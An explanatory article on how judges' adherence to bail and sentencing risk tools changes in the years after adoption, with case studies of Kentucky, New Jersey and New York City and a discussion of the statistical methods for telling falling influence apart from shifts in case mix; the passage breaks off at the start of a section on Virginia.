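# How human adherence to risk tools changes in the years after adoption

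## Recommendations, overrides and how a change in adherence is measured

A risk tool is a scoring system that estimates the chance of a bad outcome, such as a defendant missing a court date, a child coming to harm at home, or a patient reacting badly to a drug. Some risk tools are machine-learning models, but most of those in criminal courts are closer to a checklist, on which an officer adds up points for things like age and earlier convictions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk tools in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one working machine-learning system, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) counted 28 American states whose courts used such a checklist at sentencing.

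In almost all of these places, a person still makes the decision. A judge, social worker, immigration officer or doctor sees the score, usually with a recommended action, and can decide otherwise. By the tool's fifth year, the same person or a successor may respond to its scores differently than in its first month.

Some people worry that staff may eventually stop using a risk tool, so that the agency goes on producing scores that change nothing. Others worry that staff may stop questioning it, so that the human review meant to catch the tool's mistakes becomes a formality. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) discusses both tendencies, which psychologists call algorithm aversion and automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even where the evidence favours the algorithm, and it leads people to follow the tool too little. Automation bias is an excessive reliance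 on automated advice, which complex tasks and time pressure seem to make worse. In the courts, *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines judges' resistance to a risk tool, while legal scholars have mostly feared deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence so far that judges over-rely on scores, but they draw on only one study of change over time, from Virginia, and call for more research that follows overrides across the years.

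Decay is a fall in the use of a tool after an initial rise at adoption. One of several possible causes is habituation, in which a person responds less to a signal because they have met it many times before. But before explaining a fall, researchers need to establish that use really fell, which is harder than it looks from a chart of override rates.

### One case, from data to decision

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who have had risk scores since the mid-2000s. It reproduces the report that a judge received on one defendant, with the name blacked out.

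The city's pretrial services agency first gathers the defendant's current age, age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges, and parole or probation status. Each item carries a fixed number of points. The points add up to two totals, one for the risk of missing court (0 to 73) and one for the risk of a new arrest (0 to 30), and the agency then converts each total into a score from 1 to 6. Judges see only these scores, though they can work out the totals. The defendant in the report scored 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest.

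A recommendation is the action that somebody chose to attach to a prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes the two because the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations. How much risk justifies a night in jail is a policy question, which this city settles with a fixed table. Under the table, the recommendation is release without conditions for about a quarter of defendants, release with regular check-ins by phone or in person for 59%, and detention for the remaining 16%, who have the top score for a new arrest. For the defendant in the report, the recommendation was release with in-person check-ins.

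The report also noted that the defendant was homeless and faced a charge of endangering the welfare of children, facts that the scores leave out. A pretrial officer had reviewed the file and proposed a harsher outcome, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness, and the defendant's existing pretrial release for similar charges. Officers in this city need a supervisor's approval to propose an override, which they do in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Judges generally decide from these pages before the hearing begins. The hearing usually takes less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail.

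If the judge detains this defendant, the decision is an override, meaning a human decision that differs from the recommendation. Some sources call it dissent, deviation or non-concurrence. If the judge lets the recommendation stand, it counts as adherence, whatever the judge thought of the score. A decision can be an override even if nobody labels it as one. Angelova and colleagues identified overrides afterwards by comparing what the table recommended with what happened to the defendant.

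The rules on who may override a tool, and what an override requires, vary widely. The city's judges may override for any reason. In Kentucky, as Albright describes it, a judge on the phone to a pretrial officer needed only to say a few words, such as "flight risk". OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022), a procedure from a Californian probation department, allows only supervisors and administrators to override, and instructs front-line officers to trust the result and take questions to their superiors. High adherence among those officers would mostly measure obedience to the procedure. In Virginia, a judge who sentences outside the state's guidelines must justify it in writing, but a "low risk" result only adds diversion from jail to the list of sentences that comply. A judge who ignores the result and imposes the ordinary jail term therefore doesn't have to explain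 the decision.

Overrides can also be harsh (jailing someone the tool would release) or lenient (releasing someone the tool would detain), and a single override rate combines the two. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Harsh overrides still slightly outnumbered lenient ones because the tool recommended detention far less often than release. An agency whose override rate fell from 18% to 12% would want to know which kind had declined, since fewer harsh overrides would mean fewer people in jail, while fewer lenient ones would mean more people in jail.

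### Agreement and influence

The adherence rate is the share of recommendations that the human decision matches:

A = Pr(decision = recommendation)

The override rate is 1 − A. Agencies like this number because they can compute it from records they already keep. *Measuring What Matters* (2011), a monograph for American pretrial agencies, recommends a version of it called the "concurrence rate". Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to Pretrial Performance Measures* lists the rate of agreement between the presumptive release conditions and those judges order.

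An adherence rate includes agreement that the tool did not cause. If a judge already releases 85% of a group of defendants and a new tool recommends releasing all of them, adherence is 85% on the first day, even though the judge has not changed any decisions. If the rate is 80% five years later, that would not mean the tool had lost influence, because it never had any; the judge has become stricter for some other reason.

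A does not measure influence, which is how much the recommendation changes the decision compared with what the same person would have decided without it. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the recommendation, so researchers have to construct the comparison, and the cleanest way is to choose at random which cases come with a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a points system widely used in American bail courts. It led to a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release on a promise to return. The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. In the other cases, they could count how often the judge's decision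 matched a recommendation the judge had not seen.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decision more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Decision harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the recommendation in this court raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points to a little over 9. A monitoring report would have shown adherence of about three quarters and made the tool seem more influential than it was, because most of that agreement occurred even without the recommendation.

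Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, offer a model that makes the relation between the two quantities exact. They treat what a person actually does as a mixture of the algorithm's policy and the person's own baseline policy:

actual policy = θ × (algorithm's policy) + (1 − θ) × (baseline policy)

The model's θ is called the "adherence level", a confusing name here because θ behaves like a measure of influence. If the baseline policy would have matched the recommendation in a share B of cases, observed agreement is A = θ + (1 − θ)B, so θ = (A − B) / (1 − B). For the judge with the 85% release rate, A and B are equal and θ is zero. For Dane County, θ is 5.6 / 30.1, or about 19%. The judge there acted like someone who deferred to the tool in about one case out of five and ignored it in the rest. The model is crude, since a real judge presumably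 defers more in some kinds of cases than in others, and a net figure also hides any decisions that moved away from the recommendation. An agency cannot calculate θ from the adherence rate A without also knowing B, which almost no agency collects.

Most courts will never run a lottery, so the usual substitute is to compare release rates on either side of the score where the recommendation changes. In the mid-Atlantic city, the advice changes from release to detain when the score for a new arrest goes from 5 to 6, and the share of defendants released drops by nearly 14 percentage points at that step. Two cruder figures from the same court are overall adherence, which is 82%, and the gap in release rates between defendants recommended for release (88%) and those recommended for detention (54%). Much of that 34-point gap probably comes from differences between the two groups that judges can see,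 rather than from the tool.

### When the total moves and nobody has changed

Even if an agency has dealt with all this, or has accepted the raw adherence rate, a rise in the rate over five years doesn't necessarily mean that individual staff have come to follow the tool more, because the staff in year five are not the same group of people as in year one.

Total adherence is an average over groups, weighted by how many of the decisions each group makes:

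A(t) = sum over groups of (share of decisions at time t × adherence of the group at time t)

A group's average adherence can change because its membership changes, even if no individual behaves differently. This is called a composition effect. Suppose veterans follow 60% of recommendations and newcomers follow 80%. At the start, newcomers make 20% of the decisions, so overall adherence is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64%. Five years later, after retirements and hiring, newcomers make 60% of the decisions, so overall adherence is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72%, an increase of eight percentage points.

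The total change in adherence is the exact sum of a within-group part and a composition part. The within-group part is the change in each group's adherence multiplied by its average share over the two dates, summed across groups. The composition part is the change in each group's share multiplied by its average adherence over the two dates, summed across groups. In the example, the within-group part is zero and composition accounts for all eight points.

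The sum becomes more useful when the two parts pull against each other. Let the newcomers cool towards the tool over the same five years, from 80% to 70%:

| | Newcomers' share of decisions | Veterans' adherence | Newcomers' adherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| Year five, nobody changes | 60% | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| Year five, newcomers cool | 60% | 60% | 70% | 66% |

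In the last row, total adherence is still two points above where it began. Changes within groups lowered it by four points (an average share of 40% times a ten-point drop), while changes in composition raised it by six. Someone with only the totals would report a slight rise in trust, even though the only people who changed their behaviour now follow the tool less.

Individuals differ enough for this to matter. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges follow recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. Moving a few judges from one end of that range to another courtroom could shift a county's figure by several percentage points. The arithmetic also accounts only for the groups that the analyst defined. If the veterans who retire are the ones who override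 most often, the veterans' average adherence will rise even though those who remain behave as before, so it is safer to follow the same individuals over time.

### What else moves the raw rate

The groups in the formula can be types of case as well as types of staff. Case mix, the make-up of the cases being decided, is probably the most common reason an override rate drifts. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports John Jay College figures for New York City between 2021 and 2023. When the city's tool recommended unconditional release, judges followed it about half the time in nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones. A year with more violent arrests would therefore lower the overall rate of agreement even if every judge behaved as before. A change in the mix of recommendations can also shift the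 override rate. If the share of detain recommendations in the mid-Atlantic city rose from 16% to 30%, and judges kept overriding 54% of those and 12% of the rest, overrides would climb from 18% to about 25%.

A change in case mix may alter judges' behaviour as well as average adherence, which makes the two effects somewhat harder to separate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out simple models of how a judge might react to a series of scores. In one, the judge has a limited capacity to act on "high risk" flags and responds less to each as they become more frequent. In another, the judge responds less as visible errors accumulate. These assumptions have some support from psychology and economics, but the models do not show that judges work this way. If they do, a busier docket or a tool that flags more people would lower adherence within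 every group, even though the cause lay outside the judges.

Adherence can also change because an agency edits its tool. Virginia raised the cutoff for its "low risk" result by three points in July 2004, so the tool began to recommend diversion for somewhat riskier offenders. Judges might well reject more of those recommendations, and adherence would then fall even though their standards had not changed. Stevenson and Doleac found that the change affected too few defendants for its effect to be measured. The US immigration agency went further and removed release recommendations from its tool, so an officer who detained everyone would no longer be overriding any recommendation to release. Comparing adherence rates before and after an edit like that is close to meaningless, because the recommendations themselves have changed.

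A default is the outcome that takes effect unless a person acts to change it. Changing the default can change the adherence rate even when the risk scores stay the same. For example, an order screen that used to open blank might now open with the recommended dose filled in. A doctor who clicks through in a hurry now counts as adhering, whereas the same action used to record no decision.

Measured adherence also depends on which cases are counted. Sedgwick County's *2021 KDAI Override Report*, from a juvenile intake centre in Kansas, shows 70 overrides in 830 assessments, a rate of 8%. Detention was mandatory in 207 of those assessments, so there was nothing to override. Excluding them raises the rate to 11%. The monthly rate rose from 5% in January to 14% in July and fell back to 5% in December, but those months had only three, nine and four overrides. In Virginia, only about 70% of the offenders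 who seemed eligible for the tool had a score on file. Part of the shortfall comes from the researchers' broad definition of eligibility, but officials also told Stevenson and Doleac that staff were less likely to fill in the form when the prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. If staff stop scoring cases in which the score would be ignored, recorded adherence rises even though they are using the tool less.

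Researchers also have to choose what counts as following a recommendation. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they could not. That suits their purpose, but it means that one bail order can be recorded as adherence and an identical one as an override, depending on whether the defendant could pay. The New York figure concerns unconditional release, so a difference between the two cities' rates does not show that New York's judges are more inclined to override.

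### Reading a jump at a cutoff

Because the raw rate is easily disturbed, the stronger studies of change over time use two other methods. One is regression discontinuity, which means looking at the point where a recommendation flips.

Virginia's form for nonviolent offenders adds up points, and everyone below a cutoff gets a tick in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", meaning probation or a shorter term in place of the usual jail or prison sentence. Two people convicted of theft, one just below the cutoff and one just above it, are likely to be very similar except that only the first has the tick. If judges ignored the box, the share of people going to jail would rise smoothly with the score, with no jump at the cutoff. To estimate the tick's influence, the analyst fits one line to the cases below the cutoff and another to the cases above, then measures the vertical gap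 between the lines at the cutoff.

Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the tool's cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Across all cases where the tool recommended diversion, judges granted it in only 44%. This is the reverse of the judge with the 85% release rate, because adherence was low but the tool still influenced decisions.

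The method assumes that people just below the cutoff are like people just above it. That could fail if the probation officer or prosecutor who fills in the Virginia form changes the score slightly to get a particular defendant under the cutoff. Such gaming tends to make scores bunch up on the favourable side of the cutoff, or to make a trait such as age or criminal record jump there when it should change gradually. The bunching test was of limited use in Virginia, because many items are worth multiples of three points and the scores are lumpy everywhere. Stevenson and Doleac therefore relied on the second test, and found no jump in sex, race, age, recent convictions, type of offence or the sentence under the ordinary guidelines.

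The method has two limits when used to track a tool over the years. It measures influence on borderline cases and provides little information about people far from the cutoff. It also captures the effect of everything that changes at the cutoff. In Kentucky, the cutoff between a recommendation of release and no recommendation also separated the label "moderate" from "high", and other relevant factors changed there too. Albright therefore measured the jump at the same score before the recommendations existed and subtracted it from the later jump.

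To track influence over time, a researcher can repeat the exercise for each year or for a moving window of years. Stevenson and Doleac did this and found that Virginia's judges used the scores less over time. A shrinking jump at the cutoff is much better evidence of declining influence than a falling adherence rate is. It is also a noisier measurement, because each window contains only some of the cases and the estimate depends mainly on those near the cutoff.

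### Reading a trend before and after

The other method starts from the date of adoption and, in its simplest form, compares people on either side of it. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compare defendants booked into jail shortly before and shortly after a court adopted a risk score, and find that more of the later group were released without money bail. This is also a regression discontinuity design, but the cutoff is a date instead of a score. It is good at isolating the immediate effect of adoption, but it doesn't measure what happens years later.

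To estimate the tool's effect, researchers plot the outcome itself, such as the share of defendants released, over a long period before and after the launch. They extend the earlier trend forward as a guess at what would have happened without the tool, and take the difference between that guess and the actual outcome as the tool's effect. If the effect fades, the gap opens at adoption and then closes. The guess is the weak part of this method because it gets worse every year as elections, crime rates and new laws also affect the outcome.

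Virginia's nonviolent tool applied to only some offenders, so Stevenson and Doleac could compare how outcomes changed for eligible and ineligible offenders between the two years before adoption and the two years after. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. They estimated an effect on incarceration very close to zero, even though the same tool produced a 6-point jump at its cutoff. Judges appear to have become more lenient with people the tool recommended for diversion and harsher with the rest, and these changes cancelled out in the average. An unchanged average incarceration rate after adoption is therefore weak evidence that judges are ignoring a tool.

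A comparison group does not help when another change affects only one of the groups on the same day. Kentucky introduced its bail recommendations in June 2011 through a law with about 110 sections, one of which required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. People who received citations no longer came before a bail judge, so the remaining defendants faced more serious charges on average. Release rates could have fallen for that reason alone, even if judges were as lenient as before. Albright used the police department's operating procedures to identify the affected charges and dropped all cases involving them, both from the nearly three months of data before the law took effect and from the two years after it.

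## Kentucky's return to earlier bail habits and the record in other courts

Kentucky made a risk tool a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Judges at first released many more people without money bail, but much of that increase disappeared over the next five years. This decline is easier to establish than the common claim that judges went back to old habits.

### What the 2011 law required

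Bail is the set of conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial. A judge can require money or grant non-financial release, where the defendant promises to return to court and sometimes has to meet other conditions. A defendant with a $500 bail goes home if they can pay it and otherwise stays in jail, so researchers have to track the type of bail and actual release separately.

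Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463 after a decade of growth in the state's jails and prisons, and the law took effect on 8 June 2011. The state's judges had had access to some form of risk tool since the 1970s, but courts used it inconsistently, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) explain in a brief for the American Constitution Society. The new law required judges to consider the risk level in every case and made release without a money bond the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges kept the final decision and could override the default with a few words.

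The tool was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history but also about things like a verified local address. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of those in the cases Albright studied, but judges could refuse. Before the law, judges had granted such release to 32% of defendants. Albright calculates that to match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

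### The rise and the decline

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed 1,030,732 Kentucky cases from July 2009 to July 2016. She fitted smoothed trends over time and measured how far they shifted when the law took effect. Non-financial release rose from 35% to 57% for low-risk defendants, from 15% to 31% for moderate-risk defendants, and from 21% to 34% overall. (Albright's starting figure of 32% is higher than Stevenson's 21% because the two studies select and count cases differently.)

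Since the law recommended non-financial release for everyone at low or moderate risk, the later percentages for those two groups are also adherence rates. The earlier percentages show how often judges would have agreed with the recommendation before it existed. Using both, θ, the measure of influence from the previous section, is (57 − 35) / (100 − 35), or about 34%, for low-risk defendants and (31 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 19%, for moderate-risk defendants. Even at its strongest, the default changed only about a third of the low-risk decisions it could have changed, and about a fifth of the moderate-risk ones. Both figures are probably too high, because they include the effects of everything else HB 463 did on the same day.

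In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool that Dane County later tested. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, with weights that its developers derived from a dataset of 750,000 observations. Stevenson's estimates on either side of the two changes were as follows:

| | Just before HB 463 | Just after HB 463 | Just before the PSA | Just after the PSA |
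|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-financial release | 21% | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Out of jail within three days | 63% | 67% | 64% | 65% |

After rising in July 2013, the rate of non-financial release fell again. By January 2016 more than half of the original 13-point gain had been lost, which puts the rate below about 27.5%. This second decline was steeper than the first, with a drop of at least 7 points in the 30 months after the PSA was introduced, compared with 3 points in the 25 months before.

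The change in bail did little to get people out of jail, as the second row of the table shows. Non-financial release rose by 13 points in 2011, but the share of defendants out within three days rose by only 4 points. Much of the difference arose because judges granted non-financial release to many people who would otherwise have been given a low cash bail, paid it and left anyway. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the default every time.

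Between mid-2011 and mid-2013, Kentucky lost about a quarter of its gain in non-financial release (3 points of 13) but about three quarters of its gain in actual release (3 points of 4). The figures are rounded, so these fractions are imprecise, but the gap is large. If judges had only gone back to setting low cash bail for people who could afford it, the release rate would hardly have changed. Either they withdrew non-financial release mainly from people who couldn't pay, or they set higher amounts for people who already had money bail, or the defendants had changed. Stevenson and Doleac add that the release rate eventually fell below its pre-reform level, although judges in January 2016 may still have been granting non-financial release more often than in early 2011.

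### Whether judges went back to old habits

"Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020), and the abstract of her article describes the decline in similar terms. This accurately describes the statewide rate. Taken as an explanation, however, it means that the same judges, faced with the same sort of defendant, gradually went back to deciding as they had before 2011, which the statewide trend cannot establish. Stevenson cautions that the causes of the longer trends are harder to identify than those of the jumps.

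Judges may have been responding to results. Stevenson found that failures to appear in court and crime by people awaiting trial both increased after the reform. A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss hearings, often in the same courtroom, but will never find out which of the people in jail would have turned up. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a separate Kentucky programme that released low-level arrestees automatically, without money bail. The paper found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised non-appearance by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on rearrests. A judge who became stricter after watching more defendants fail to appear would be revising a policy in the light of experience rather than sliding back into habit, but either would produce the same decline over time.

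The cases may also have changed. HB 463 diverted some minor offences from arrest to citation, and if police took a year or two to adopt the practice fully, the average case before a bail judge would have become more serious during that time. A shift from low-risk to high-risk defendants is unlikely to fully explain the fall in release, because Stevenson and Doleac describe the fall specifically among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But charges could have become more serious within those two groups. The groups themselves also changed in July 2013, when the PSA began sorting people by different criteria from the old checklist, so someone rated moderate risk in 2012 might have been rated low risk in 2014 with the same record.

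Urban and rural counties also diverged during these years, which makes it harder to explain the statewide change by a single cause. The same law, with the same default, applied in both. If its effect was fading everywhere, it was fading at different speeds or had been larger in some counties to begin with. Local conditions such as crowded jails, prosecutors' policies or the attitudes of a few judges presumably mattered too.

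Stevenson and Doleac found that some judges granted non-financial release to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants and others to almost none, with the median judge at 37%. These are pooled rates, so they don't show which judges changed. With differences this large, turnover among judges could easily change the rate in a single county. But it would lower the statewide rate only if the judges who left were consistently more lenient than their successors, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

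Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told The Intercept that judges were "overriding the findings of the risk assessment tool". Weak enforcement made overrides easy, but it can't by itself explain the timing of the decline, since an override took no more effort in 2011 than in 2016. It could have contributed if judges learned only gradually that nobody challenged a reason as thin as "flight risk". It also helps explain why nothing stopped the decline once it began.

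The July 2013 rise is perhaps the best evidence that a launch's effect on judges fades. Both times the state launched a tool, non-financial release rose at once and then slipped, as one would expect if a launch brings training and attention that later lapse. But the new tool may also have put more people in the categories with a release recommendation, which would have raised the rate without any renewed effort by judges. Nobody can separate these explanations without data on the same judges over time. It seems safe to conclude that the reform's effect on bail shrank, and it is likely, though unproven, that many judges became less willing to follow the default.

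### How a recommendation protects a judge, and how the protection could fade

The recommendation may have influenced judges because, in Albright's account, it shielded them from some of the blame for their decisions, whether or not it helped them predict risk. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public blames the judge. If the law recommended the release, some of that blame falls on the legislature instead.

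Albright's model compares what each choice costs the judge. Money bail may leave the defendant in jail, so its expected cost is the chance of detention multiplied by the cost of detaining someone. Lenient bail may lead to misconduct, so its expected cost is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame that follows. The judge picks whichever is cheaper:

set money bail if Pr(detained) × cost of detaining < Pr(misconduct) × cost of blame

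Suppose, for illustration, that a defendant has a 40% chance of being unable to pay money bail and a 15% chance of misconduct. The judge assigns a penalty of 10 to detention and 40 to being blamed for a mistake. The expected penalty is 0.40 × 10 = 4 for money bail and 0.15 × 40 = 6 for lenient bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release halves the penalty for blame to 20, the expected penalty for lenient bail falls to 3 and the judge chooses it, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 15%.

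Kentucky was a good place to test this because the risk levels existed before the recommendations did. If a recommendation only conveyed information, adding one to a risk level the judge already knew should not have changed bail decisions. But some judges had been ignoring the levels before 2011, so Albright had to estimate how often judges had used them. She looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, and compared how sharply bail decisions shifted there before and after the law. The comparison implied that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff for high risk. It also increased lenient bail by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges with no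 risk factors, whose low risk would almost certainly have been clear to judges without a label.

Her data end in June 2013, and these estimates average over the two years after the law, so they cannot show whether the effect was shrinking. In the model, three changes would shrink it. If the blame for a mistake climbs back from 20 to 30 in the example, the judge's expected loss from lenient bail rises to 4.5, and the judge returns to money bail. The same happens if the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct rises from 15% to 21%, which raises the expected loss from lenient bail to 4.2. It also happens if the judge comes to mind detention less, because lowering the loss assigned to detention from 10 to 7 reduces the expected loss from money bail to 2.8, below the 3 for lenient bail.

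All of these could have happened in Kentucky. The increase in failures to appear would have raised judges' estimates of misconduct. Judges might also have been less reluctant to detain people once the budget worries behind HB 463 were no longer in the news, though that is speculation. The legislature's instructions probably protected judges from blame better in the first year of a well-publicised reform than in the fifth. Kentucky's judges face elections, and Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges sentence more harshly as an election approaches. But an election effect should rise and fall with the electoral calendar, so it would not by itself produce a decline over several years. Bad publicity could also suddenly weaken judges' protection from blame. Albright points to the finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was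 arrested for a violent crime.

The cover a tool gives judges also depends on other people respecting it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges use pretrial scores, starts from the point that a score which misrepresents risk can damage the legitimacy of the official who relies on it. A judge who thinks the public considers the tool unreliable gains little protection from citing it. On this account, judges could come to follow the tool less even if they knew it still predicted as well as ever.

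### Kentucky after 2016

Later figures from Kentucky are snapshots that don't extend Stevenson's series. Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* puts the share of cases subject to money bail at nearly 60%. That would leave a little over 40% without it, which is more than at the peak in 2013. This isn't clear evidence of a recovery, because the total may include releases that no judge decided. The automatic release programme that Albright studied would raise the share of all arrestees who leave without paying, but it would lower the judges' own rate by removing the easiest cases from their dockets.

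The differences between places remained large. *Justice on a Budget*, in the Kentucky Law Journal, describes non-financial release as uncommon across the state and reports that only 17% of Boyd County defendants received it in 2018. That is below the statewide rate before HB 463.

### New Jersey since 2017

New Jersey also adopted the PSA, as part of a much larger reform that took effect in January 2017, and money bail has not come back there. In 2018 judges ordered it for 102 of 44,383 eligible defendants, 90 of whom had already violated their conditions of release, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature*. A one-day count in 2012 found more than 1,500 people in the state's jails on bail of $2,500 or less. The equivalent number had stayed under 100 for five years in a row, according to the Judiciary's report on 2022 to 2024.

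The law gives New Jersey judges much less room to return to earlier practice than judges had in Kentucky, who could do so in any case with a few words of explanation. New Jersey judges cannot detain anyone on their own initiative. The prosecutor must first file a motion, and without one the defendant goes free, usually with some level of monitoring. A judge who departs from the recommendation must explain why, according to a New Jersey Judiciary summary of the statute. Stevenson and Doleac point to another difference: the governor appoints New Jersey's judges, and both governors of the period supported the reform. In terms of Albright's model, a judge there risks less blame for releasing a defendant.

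None of this means that New Jersey's judges follow the PSA more faithfully. The figures above describe outcomes, not adherence, and the detention statistics are the nearest substitute:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jailed arrestees for whom prosecutors sought detention | 43.7% | 49.0% |
| Share of decided motions that judges granted | 57.4% | 51.2% |
| Detention orders | 8,043 | 8,669 |

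Prosecutors asked for detention more often in the second year and judges granted a smaller share of these requests, but the number of people detained still rose by 8%. The lower grant rate could mean that judges were resisting detention or that prosecutors had begun filing weaker motions. We can't draw conclusions about the tool from this rate without knowing the recommendation in each case.

Judges could also override recommendations when choosing a level of monitoring. In 2018 they released only 9% of these defendants with no monitoring and put 35% on the two strictest levels. A judge who distrusted a recommendation for light monitoring could order more. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* examines how often prosecutors in a random sample of hearings in two New Jersey courts asked for a different level from the one recommended, and whether judges agreed. Repeating that study every few years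 would show whether these departures are becoming more common.

Even a complete set of matched records would be hard to read as a single series, because New Jersey has kept changing the rules that turn a score into a recommendation. Judiciary officials proposed the first changes in May 2017, within months of the launch. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled that, for most offences, a recommendation against release cannot justify detention if it rests only on the type of charge. Judges then had to find further reasons before following some recommendations, so adherence might have fallen only because they were obeying the court. A law of June 2022 required pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges (New Jersey Judiciary, 2022), and from then on detaining such a defendant counted as adherence.

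### New York City from 2020 to 2023

New York City does have adherence rates for separate years. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, matched judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city introduced the current version of the tool in late 2019. It scores the likelihood that a defendant will attend every court date from 0 to 25, and recommended 88% of defendants for release on recognizance, meaning release with no bail or supervision. The table shows how often judges granted that release when the tool recommended it:

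| | City, 2021 | City, 2023 | Queens, 2021 | Queens, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felonies | 31% | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| Nonviolent felonies | 54% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Misdemeanours | 84% | 82% | 86% | 78% |

Adherence fell slightly citywide. For violent felonies, two earlier figures are also available, 44% in 2020 before the pandemic reached the city's courts in mid-March and 33% in the last quarter of that year. The four figures together appear to show a sharp drop in the tool's first year, followed by near stability. The drop isn't usable as evidence that adherence decayed because judges lost interest in the new tool, since its effects can't be separated from those of other events. A sweeping bail reform had taken effect in January 2020, the state amended it within months, and the pandemic disrupted both the courts and the flow of arrests.

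The share of violent felony defendants who got the recommended release fell by only 1 percentage point from 2021 to 2023, but Goh and colleagues found a 5-point fall after adjusting for charges, criminal history, demographics and borough. The defendants in 2023 must therefore have been, on average, people judges were more willing to release, which hid most of the decline. Over the same period, judges also became 4 points less likely to set bail or order detention in these cases. They departed from the recommendation more often, but more of the departures were to the milder option of supervised release.

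The law also changed in 2022, when the state made three factors applicable in every case: a history of violating protection orders, a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the current allegations involve serious harm. The release tool does not score any of them directly. Adherence in firearm and weapons cases fell from 14% in 2021 to 10% in 2023. Some judges may have been applying the amended statute more closely, which would lower adherence regardless of what they thought of the tool.

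Goh and colleagues also caution that their data can't show whether judges looked at the recommendation at all. In the Bronx, for example, judges followed 72% of recommendations to release people charged with nonviolent felonies, the highest rate of any borough. But they followed only 67% of recommendations against release in such cases, compared with at least 91% in the other boroughs. Bronx judges released people more often than their colleagues did whatever the tool recommended, so their high adherence to release recommendations probably reflects their own leniency. The published rates by borough, race and score each pool all three years, so they show differences between groups of cases but not whether those differences grew.

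In Queens, adherence fell by 8 to 11 points in every category of charge, although the borough had the same tool and state law as the rest of the city. Prosecutors may be part of the reason, since each borough has its own district attorney and older research in the city found that prosecutors' bail requests strongly influence judges. The adherence study was not designed to isolate the effect of prosecutors.

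Staten Island moved in the opposite direction. Its judges followed 26% of release recommendations in violent felony cases in 2021 and 35% in 2023, and the increase remained after adjustment. Goh and colleagues report that judges in the other four boroughs became more likely to set bail in violent felony cases, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in bail across the city. Their model uses Staten Island as the comparison, so some of that apparent rise may only reflect Staten Island's judges setting bail less often.

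## The fading influence of Virginia's sentencing risk score

Virginia offers better evidence of fading influence than Kentucky or New York City because researchers estimated how much a recommendation changed sentences in successive years, not only how often judges agreed with it. The estimates suggest that influence fell within about three years of the statewide launch, but they are too imprecise to show by how much.

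### What the tool recommended

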